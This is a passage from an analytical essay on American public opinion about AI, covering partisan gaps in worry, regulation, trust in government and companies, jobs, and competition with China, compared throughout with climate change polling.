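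Part of that difference comes from the kind of question. When asked how concerned they are about the end of the human race, some people answer according to how likely they think it is, and others according to how terrible it would be, even if they consider it very improbable. The climate extinction question asked about likelihood, so people had less reason to say yes. A poll that asked Republicans how concerned they were about climate change ending the human race would probably find more than 16% concerned.

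In spring 2026, 18% of Republicans were very concerned about AI causing human extinction. In Gallup's March poll, 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming or climate change. The Gallup question doesn't mention extinction, and people could worry a great deal because of floods, heat or higher insurance bills. The strongest answer should therefore be easier to give on climate, yet three times as many Republicans gave it on AI.

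The two divides also look different over time. Gallup's 6% is a record low, so the climate gap reflects very low worry on the right as well as high worry on the left. On AI extinction, worry among conservatives barely changed, from 45% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, and the gap opened because liberals' views shifted. Climate change has no recent example of a gap opening while nearly half of conservatives stayed worried.

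## Do the parties differ on other worries about AI?

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI would end humanity. But on more ordinary questions, such as whether people feel comfortable relying on AI or are concerned about its spread in daily life, conservatives and Republicans were warier until about 2023. By mid-2025 the parties were equally wary on the longest-running of these questions, and in polls from 2026 Democrats are usually more worried than Republicans, by 4 to 24 points depending on the question.

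### When conservatives were warier

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, by the marketing researchers Castelo and Ward (2021), provides the main academic evidence for the early pattern. It reports five survey experiments on trust in AI. In the first, 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read a short text about AI's promise and dangers. They then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it is to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driving and in general, how comfortable they would be doing so, and how conservative they were.

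People who were more socially conservative were less comfortable with driverless cars (a correlation of −0.20), AI in general (−0.14) and its use in medical diagnosis (−0.12). These correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is at most 4% here, compared with 42% for Kahan's correlation of −0.65 for the risk from global warming.

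Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see more risk in it. They use a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between conservatism and comfort runs through perceived risk. For medical diagnosis, each standard deviation of conservatism went with 0.13 standard deviations more perceived risk, and each standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.67 standard deviations less comfort. The product, −0.09, is about three-quarters of the total link of −0.12.

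The calculation assumes that people perceive a risk first and feel uncomfortable as a result. But someone who dislikes the idea of a computer diagnosing them may call it risky for that reason. The coefficient between the two ratings is −0.67, so they may measure nearly the same feeling.

The result also depended on what the AI was used for. In a later experiment, conservatives trusted AI less than liberals did for tasks with serious consequences, but not for trivial ones. In the first study, conservatism barely correlated with the perceived risk of AI in general (0.05, too small to distinguish from zero), even though participants had just read that AI might one day "manipulate or hurt humans." On that rating, the closest to the one Kahan used, AI was about as weakly tied to politics as nanotechnology.

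Castelo and Ward attributed the pattern to temperament, citing research that found conservatives prefer the familiar and react more strongly to threats. If temperament were the main cause, conservatives should have stayed the warier side as AI spread, but in polls they haven't. Temperament could still affect the narrower attitudes that Castelo and Ward measured, since someone can refuse to ride in a driverless car without worrying much about AI in general.

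### Concerned or excited

The best record of the change comes from Pew, which has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 wording was slightly different, but that probably matters little, because the 2022 result was almost the same.

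The national figure has been flat since 2023, but opinion within the parties has shifted. In both 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited in a survey of 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

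Both parties became more concerned between 2021 and 2023, with concern among Democrats rising from 31% to 46%. Over the next two years, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans, from 59% to 50%, and rose by 5 points among Democrats. Most of that swing came from Republicans, whereas on the extinction question liberals' views changed and conservatives' did not.

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement about AI, so it is a poor guide to how much people worry. Someone who is both very worried and very excited belongs in the "equally" group, and so does someone who feels little of either. Republicans could therefore have been ahead on this measure in 2023 because Democrats were more excited, even if the two parties worried to the same degree.

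The parties did differ when people were asked only about worry. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults for the second wave of Pulse, its tracking survey of American attitudes, and asked how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Democrats worried more than Republicans, with independents in between. A few months later, Pew found the parties level.

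Worry in Pulse was widespread but mild. Most adults worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%). Worry had risen since 2023. Rethink Priorities estimates that a randomly chosen adult from the 2025 survey had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Compared with the first wave, in summer 2024, the figure was 51%, so most of the rise came before then.

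About half of Pulse's respondents rated their agreement with several statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.2 for a statement that AI poses severe dangers and 1.4 for one about harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, and agreement with both was lowest among Republicans and highest among Democrats, with independents in between. Rethink Priorities concludes that the public doesn't share the rivalry between advocates who focus on extinction and those who focus on present harms. If so, a party gap on everyday worries could carry over to catastrophic ones, because many people hold both.

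*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. It breaks the result down by age, not by party. The total rose by only 2 points from 2025, which limits how far the parties can have moved. Pew's two party groups cover nearly all adults, so if concern had risen by 10 points among Democrats, it would have had to fall by about 6 among Republicans.

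The age gap reversed, as the party gap did. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

### The polls since late 2025

Worry about AI began to grow faster on the left before 2026. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that the rise was 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats. The rise among Republicans must have been much smaller, only about 3 points if each party made up about 43% of the voters and independents the rest.

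The changes within groups are less certain than the national one. With about 300 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on their 13-point rise would be about 8 points. Still, liberals also became more worried in the extinction series.

Most voters favored neither party on AI in early 2026. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 20% thought Republicans were better on AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Another 33% thought both parties inadequate, and 24% saw little difference. In the same poll, 57% thought that AI's costs outweighed its benefits, against 34% who thought the reverse. Fortune (2026) reports that 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively.

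In a May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that the parties differed more on AI's economic benefits than on its pace of development or its long-term effect on society. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that AI development is moving too fast (77% vs. 68%) and to be pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society (59% vs. 46%). On economics, 48% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought it very unlikely that AI would bring gains that benefit everyone.

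The partisan gap on shared gains is partly a difference in how strongly people doubt them. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought such gains at least slightly unlikely, but Democrats were more likely to choose the most doubtful answer. The gap would look wider if a pollster reported only that answer than if the two doubtful answers were combined.

In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. This 24-point gap (phi = 0.24) is the widest in any of these polls. Chance can't explain it, because its margin of error would be about 7 points even with only 350 people from each party. But the same caution applies here, because the figures cover only the strongest answer, and many of the other Republicans may have thought the risks somewhat serious.

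Independents, at 45%, were 8 points below Democrats and 16 points above Republicans, so Republicans stood apart on this question. In May, Democrats stood apart, because independents were closer to Republicans on the pace of development (69%) and on pessimism (50%). The questions differ, so this doesn't show that independents changed their views, but it does mean that a party gap on AI can arise because one party is unusually worried or because the other is unusually calm.

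### AI companies

Over two years, Republicans and Democrats have come to differ more in their views of the companies that build AI. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had come to see AI more positively over the past year.

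OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a party gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If people were judging only AI as a technology, the two companies should have similar gaps, so views of each company's politics probably play a part. The gap also widened for Meta, X and TikTok, which many people know mainly as social networks, so some of the change in OpenAI's reputation may reflect a change in how the parties see large technology companies.

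Pew's evidence is cleaner because the wording and the pollster stayed the same. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the figures were 53% and 65% in February 2026. The national figure was 59% both times, even though the parties had moved apart, and the same happened on the question about concern and excitement.

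Republicans may have begun to cool toward AI as well. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group, though they were still the group most likely to have that trust. The two results are compatible if Republican trust rose after 2024 and then started to fall.

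### Jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and in Gallup's survey 79% expect fewer over the next 10. *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, from the polling firm Change Research, describes job loss as a top concern for Republicans, Democrats and independents. In the Fox News poll, more than 4 in 10 voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap.

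The parties differ more when pollsters ask about people's own work. The most detailed study, *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), uses Gallup's panel of American workers. Its first version covers 17,369 people aged 25 to 65 from spring 2024 to the end of 2025. Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the party they had most recently named and left out people who had only ever called themselves independent.

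In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week. Castelo and Ward had predicted that liberals would adopt AI faster because they trusted it more. Bloom and Makridis find that education is another reason for the gap.

They show this with a regression that uses both party and education to predict whether a worker uses AI often. The coefficient on party is then the difference that remains between Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education.

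Their published figures are enough to redo the calculation by hand. Over the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI often. Within each party, college graduates were 16.2 points more likely to do so than people with no college education, and people with some college were 5.3 points more likely. Among Democrats, 57% were graduates and 23% had some college. Among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 30%. The difference in education therefore accounts for

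(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 = 4.0 points.

Subtracting this from 4.8 leaves 0.8 points, which is the regression coefficient and is too small to distinguish from zero. When Bloom and Makridis also compared people of similar age and family situation in the same state, occupation and industry, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI often.

Democrats do use AI more at work in the raw data, and the controls help to explain why. Even when a party gap in an attitude or habit is due to education, knowing someone's party still helps to predict that attitude or habit. Controlling for occupation can also hide part of the effect of politics, if politics influences which occupations people choose.

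Worry about losing one's job did not follow the same pattern. Gallup asked workers how likely their job was to be eliminated within five years because of technology or AI. In the first version of the paper, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it somewhat or very likely. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 36% of the time.

In a revised version with data from the first quarter of 2026, Bloom and Makridis report a 4.2-point gap between the parties that education and occupation do not explain. Democrats are presumably still more worried. The gap is small, with a phi of about 0.06 if the average is still near 14%, and it is based on a single quarter.

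The gap appeared within a few months, which makes a change in beliefs a more likely cause than a change in circumstances. Democrats work in jobs that are slightly more exposed to AI, but that difference already existed in 2024 and had barely grown by the end of 2025, so it can't easily explain the gap. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's work does. Brookings researchers who mapped exposure to AI by county also attribute its political geography to where people work and what skills they have.

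Other polls find wider gaps when they ask about worry rather than likelihood. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in June 2026, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that someone in their household would lose a job to AI, according to Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. The State of AI reports that 53% of all respondents were worried. That is roughly four times the share of workers who told Gallup that they would probably lose their own job. The figures can differ because people can worry about an outcome they consider unlikely, and because the Reuters/Ipsos question covers everyone in the household.

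Gadget Review connects this party gap with education, because graduates use AI more and worry more about job loss. But education can't explain much of the gap. If Democrats are 27 points more likely than Republicans to have a degree, as in the Gallup panel, graduates would have to be about 52 points more worried than non-graduates to produce a 14-point party gap. The State of AI describes worry as almost even across education levels.

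Age doesn't explain the gap well either. Axios reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages, and suggests that the shift partly reflects young people's anxieties, since young voters lean left. But 42% of Gen Z expected such harm, only 9 points more than millennials, the least worried generation. Even if Gen Z's share of Democrats were 20 points larger than its share of Republicans, that would account for less than 2 points of the 8-point party gap.

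### Surveys that find little difference

Several surveys from 2025 found little difference between the parties. The clearest example is a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. Eom, Mackey and colleagues call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue." Similar shares of Democrats (27%) and Republicans (29%) expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial.

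Age mattered much more than party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% considered AI very or extremely risky, compared with 44% of those 65 and older. The share was between 48% and 49% at every level of education. So although education explains why Democrats use AI more, it would not have made them more worried about AI in this survey.

Democrats were more favorable to AI on another question in the survey, with 54% supporting federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. People can worry about a technology and still want the government to study it, and Democrats may be more willing to fund research of any kind.

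In a 2025 University of Chicago poll, Democrats were, as usual, slightly more worried than Republicans. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the economy, and 30% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans expected it to do more harm than good to them personally. Tech Brew also lists surveys by the University of Maryland, by YouGov for the University of Massachusetts Amherst and by the AI Policy Institute in which members of both parties feared AI and supported regulating it. All of these surveys came before 2026.

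The table puts the results with a party breakdown in order of date.

| Answer | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop | Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 | −0.13 |
| More concerned than excited | Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | 0.01 |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 0.02 |
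| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 | 0.12 |
| AI development is moving too fast | YouGov | May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 | 0.10 |
| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effect | YouGov | May 2026 | 59% | 46% | 13 | 0.13 |
| Gains for everyone are very unlikely | YouGov | May 2026 | 48% | 31% | 17 | 0.17 |
| Worried about AI taking a job in the household | Gadget Review | June 2026 | 61% | 47% | 14 | 0.14 |
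| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 | 0.24 |

The Wisconsin and September results are the hardest to reconcile. Both questions are about the risks of AI in general and both sets of figures count only strong answers, yet the party gap is 2 points in Wisconsin and 24 in September. Differences in method may explain part of this. Wisconsin's respondents first read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, music recommendations and medical research, which could have made them think of uses that neither party objects to. YouGov's party groups also exclude independents who lean toward a party, which tends to widen its gaps.

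These differences are unlikely to add up to 22 points, so some of the gap probably opened during the eleven months between the two surveys. Two other results are consistent with this. On Pew's question about companies, the parties moved from level to 12 points apart with the same wording. Bloom and Makridis found that the gap on job risk appeared between the end of 2025 and early 2026.

Even the September gap is about half as wide as Pew's gap on whether climate change is a very big problem for the country. The parties now differ about as much on how serious AI's risks are as they do on health care costs.

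## Do the parties disagree about what to do about AI risk?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want safeguards on AI, though some may not trust anyone to provide them, and some may want them only if the trade-offs are small. The parties agree most on the goals of AI policy. They differ more on whether the government is doing enough and whether to trust it, and Republicans tend to give more weight to competition with China.

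### Support for safeguards

Similar proportions of Democrats and Republicans supported two goals for AI policy in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted September 24 to 28, 2026. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

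The parties differed more on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was advancing too fast (phi = 0.23). The gap was only 5 points in a YouGov (2026) poll from May 29 to June 1, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The parties probably moved apart over the summer, although the two pollsters recruit respondents differently, so their gaps aren't strictly comparable. The margin of error on AP-NORC's gap is only about 6 points if each party made up two-fifths of its sample, and YouGov's September question on whether AI's risks are very serious also showed a gap of more than 20 points.

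In the Quinnipiac University poll that found 73% of adults concerned about a threat to human survival, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" had 86% support and 9% opposition. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 47% said companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

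Even without a breakdown by party, Quinnipiac's totals limit how far the parties can differ on safety standards. If Republicans made up a quarter of adults and every opponent was a Republican, 36% of Republicans would have opposed the standards. The true figure is presumably lower, because some Democrats and independents would have opposed them too.

In Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans nationally favored working toward an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, compared with 63% of independents. Independents were also the least concerned about extinction in YouGov's spring survey, so people attached to either party may have stronger views about AI.

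The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that polls on AI regulation, found a somewhat larger gap on a domestic rule. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release (phi = 0.13).

Support is also high for holding AI companies liable for harm. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, with a national sample and separate samples in six states, five of them Republican. About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. When asked about particular cases, 69% would hold a company liable if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if its AI gave instructions to a terrorist,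 but only 43% would if an AI gave a student wrong study help. Support in the six states was mostly at or above the national average, especially for the catastrophic cases, so it doesn't come only from Democratic areas.

Some of this agreement is easy to give, because nobody campaigns for AI to escape human control, and a treaty or a review process sounds reasonable when the question mentions no drawback. Some climate policies also have broad support. For example, 85% of conservative Republicans supported federal money for storing carbon in soil. The parties can therefore agree on a safeguard while deeply divided over the risk it addresses, so this agreement doesn't show that AI will stay less partisan than climate change.

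### Has the government done too little?

A question about whether the government is doing enough allows a better comparison with climate. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked it about AI in two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, in February–March and June–July 2026, and 1,241 people answered both. The table gives the party results from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

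| On regulating AI, the government has done | Democrats, Feb.–Mar. | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, Feb.–Mar. | Republicans, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| About the right amount | 13% | 12% | 38% | 31% |
| Too much | 9% | 8% | 7% | 9% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans in the share answering "too little" was 24 points in the first survey and 22 in the second (phi = 0.25 and 0.24). The second survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the gap. The gap is too large to be sampling error, but the 2-point drop could be. The national share answering "too little" rose from 65% to 68%, which is also within sampling error.

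Few people in either party thought the government had regulated AI too much. In the summer, 58% of Republicans said it had regulated AI too little and 9% said too much. Most Republicans who disagreed with the majority of Democrats thought the current amount of regulation was about right.

The parties are much further apart on climate. In Kennedy and Pula's survey, which used similar methods and party groups and a question of nearly the same form, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government does too little about climate, a gap of 56 points. Democrats were 7 points less likely to say "too little" about AI than about climate, while Republicans were 27 points more likely. The smaller gap on AI therefore comes mostly from Republicans who want the government to do more.

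### Does policy divide the parties more than risk does?

Annenberg's Democratic and Republican respondents disagreed less about AI's effects than about the government's response. In the summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next 10 years to be negative, a 5-point gap. On specific effects, the gap was 9 points for privacy and for children's safety online, 16 for jobs and 21 for the environment, just below the 22-point gap on regulation.

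This doesn't settle whether policy itself is more divisive, because "the government" in 2026 meant a Republican administration. A Democrat could answer "too little" out of dislike for the president, and a Republican could answer "about right" out of loyalty.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Both surveys asked whether the government should regulate AI at all. Support for regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The party gap halved, from 32 points to 16, and the correlation between party and support (phi) fell from 0.33 to 0.19. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, the margin of error on the 16-point narrowing is about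 12 points, so the narrowing was probably real.

Officials from both parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats supported more of the policies. Hatz and colleagues conclude that party shapes policy preferences more strongly than expectations. The pattern among officials in 2023 resembles the one in Annenberg's 2026 data, even though a Democrat was president in 2023, so it is harder to attribute the whole policy gap to opinions of whoever is in office.

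But the list of policies included higher corporate taxes, a stronger safety net and a universal basic income, which the parties were already arguing about before AI. A Republican who opposes a basic income may also oppose it as a response to AI, however worried they are about the technology. Overall, 58% of the officials rejected a basic income, the only proposal to meet strong opposition. Old disagreements about the size of government explain some of the policy gap, but Democrats were also more supportive of requiring AI systems in use to be safe, robust and fair, which is closer to a pure safety measure.

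Officials may also have divided by party before the public did. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, the public showed no political divide over a pause on some AI research. Local politicians have firmer views than most voters on what governments should do, so a party gap among them may show what positions people reach from their party's usual principles once they think the issue through.

In an article for Public Opinion Quarterly, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez, Bonikowski and Loewen studied how beliefs about AI's economic effects relate to policy preferences. They surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups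 people by similar patterns of answers without defining the groups in advance.

They found four groups. The most favorable expected AI to help workers and benefit consumers, while the most threatened expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money. People who felt threatened tended to support policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. Optimists preferred to help workers adjust, for example by paying for retraining. According to Dolan, these beliefs already line up with people's political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit this division.

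In Borwein and colleagues' account, people disagree about policy because they disagree about what AI will do. Hatz and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that people shared expectations but favored different policies. Both results can be right, because Borwein and colleagues asked who would win and lose economically, while Hatz and colleagues asked about a wider set of effects, including surveillance, misinformation and threats to democracy. Annenberg's figures fit this reading, since the partisan gap on jobs was about three times the gap on AI's overall impact. If this reading is right, economic AI policy is more likely to become partisan than safety policy. Neither Borwein nor Hatz and their colleagues asked mainly about catastrophe, so the evidence for that prediction is indirect.

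### Trust in the government and the parties

Democrats now trust the government to regulate AI less than Republicans do, a reversal since 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said this. The gap (Democrats minus Republicans) went from −16 points to 13 (phi = −0.16 and 0.14), mostly because distrust rose by 20 points among Democrats, though it also fell by 9 points among Republicans.

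The change of president in January 2025 is the obvious explanation, since people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Democrats' growing distrust of AI in general probably contributed as well. The partisan gap in confidence in AI companies swung by 13 points over the same period, compared with 29 points for the government. If the company figures reflect the general shift, a little over half of the change on government came from something else, and control of the White House is the best candidate. This split is rough, because some Democrats might also have lost confidence in AI companies because of the companies' closeness to the administration.

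The climate gap has widened over time, whereas the gap on Pew's question reversed when the White House changed hands. That reversal partly reflects people's judgment of who is in power, and the gap would probably reverse again under a Democratic president.

People with little confidence in the government may expect it to write bad rules or to write none. In 2026, most Democrats seemed closer to the second view. That February, 77% of Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little. If Pew and Annenberg reached similar Democrats, at least 51% both had little confidence in the government and thought it had done too little (74 + 77 − 100). Republicans' distrust in 2024, under a president most of them had voted against, may have had more to do with fear of overregulation.

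Almost none of this movement shows in the national totals. Pew's overall figure rose from 62% to 67%. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, almost the same share as in 2023. A CBS News poll found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

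Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% the Republican Party and 39% neither. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own side was better equipped, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party chose neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month gave Republicans a small edge. An NBC poll earlier in the year also found the parties nearly level.

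Distrust of both parties hasn't reduced the demand for rules. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). People also have little faith in letting the industry police itself, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

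Americans are less sure who should be in charge of regulating AI. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and the rest were unsure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to choose the states (15% in each party), although they are often thought to favor state regulation. More Democrats than Republicans backed the federal government (57% to 47%), and more Republicans were unsure. When Fox News offered more options in December 2025, voters split almost evenly among the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and 11% chose the president.

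### The cost of falling behind China

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But most people already think AI is developing too fast, so they may see a slowdown as a benefit. A better test is whether they would still support the standards if the US fell behind China, because few Americans would welcome that.

In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead over China.

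If the split was about even, at least 13% of all respondents thought AI might destroy humanity and still rejected a slowdown on those terms. These views can be consistent. Someone who expects China to build dangerous AI anyway may think an American slowdown would give up the lead without removing the danger. Others may consider the danger remote and give it little weight next to a loss that seems closer.

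Other polls have worded this trade-off differently, and support for caution seems to depend heavily on how plainly the question says that the United States could lose. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not suggest that the country would lose its lead. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) described both choices as risks to 1,000 registered voters. Limited regulation was the bigger risk to 43%, while 33% were more worried that strict regulation might let a country like China take the lead. Among those with an opinion, 57% therefore favored the side of regulation, while opinion was split in Politico's poll, which asked people to accept possibly falling behind. The pollsters and dates also differ, so wording may not account for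 all of the decline in support for caution across the three polls.

The party differences are less consistent. Majorities in every group preferred caution in Fox's poll, but Republicans and conservatives were more willing than Democrats and liberals to forge ahead. In Napolitan's poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats considered limited regulation the bigger risk. If there were about 350 voters from each party, the margin of error on that gap is at least 7 points, so Republicans may not have been more worried than Democrats. But the poll shows no sign that mentioning China made Republicans less willing to regulate.

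By September there was such a sign. Besides the result for Trump voters, AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competing with countries like China and growing the economy each highly important for AI policy. Democrats were more likely to want the government to minimize environmental harm. Republicans may have come to care more about the race in the months between, after the president cited China in arguing against slowing down. Or Napolitan's wording, which referred to "letting companies develop AI programs" with little oversight, may have appealed to Republicans who distrust large technology companies.

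AP-NORC asked about each priority separately, so respondents could call all of them very important. That may be why the parties agreed on human control and disagreed on China in the same survey. A Republican who wants both has not said which matters more, and a law requiring a slowdown would force that choice. The bipartisan majority for human control is therefore weaker evidence about whether people would support such a law than Politico's result is.

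Views on this question also differ with trust in AI. Gallup found that Americans preferred keeping rules for safety and security, even if development slows, to developing AI as quickly as possible. Among people who preferred the rules, 30% trusted AI somewhat or fully, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. Many people also have no firm view of the AI race. Toscano and Stone showed respondents a statement by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, without naming him. It called for cutting red tape and doing everything possible to help American companies win. Of the respondents, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither.

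### When a candidate's party is named

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on whether a politician's position on AI matters to voters. Each respondent read about one Democratic or Republican candidate for their own district who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve AI data centers. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The experiment assigned candidates at random, so differences between the groups should come from the candidate's party and position, not from the kind of people in each group.

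Harris voters strongly favored Democratic candidates who supported liability, and Trump voters strongly favored Republican candidates who did. Republican voters were roughly neutral on the other two positions nationally, but more negative in the six states with larger samples. Those in Michigan and Louisiana were especially willing to turn against a candidate who supported limiting state regulation.

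So support for at least one AI safeguard persists when a party is named, but this is a favorable case. Harm to children is an unusually sympathetic subject, and respondents heard no argument from the other side. In a real campaign, an opponent could reply that the law would help China or drive companies away, and the cost polls suggest that this would persuade some voters. Respondents were also predicting their own votes, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such predictions "with a grain of salt." Their institute had publicly opposed limits on state regulation before it ran the survey, although random assignment protects the comparison between candidates from most of the bias this could cause.

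The experiment also didn't test the effect of knowing that the leaders of one's own party have taken a side, which often matters more than the party of one local candidate. The closest real case so far is preemption, a law that would stop states from regulating AI. Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to attach it to must-pass bills, and President Trump then signed an executive order asking for a national framework that would burden AI companies as little as possible. Republican voters haven't followed them. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 16% of all voters and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI, while half of all voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules.

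This could mean that Republicans hold their views on AI firmly enough to resist their leaders, or that few of them have heard about a technical dispute over which level of government makes the rules. Voters have had decades to learn about the parties' disagreement over climate policy but hardly any time to learn about the one over preemption.

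## Do people who worry about climate change also worry about AI?

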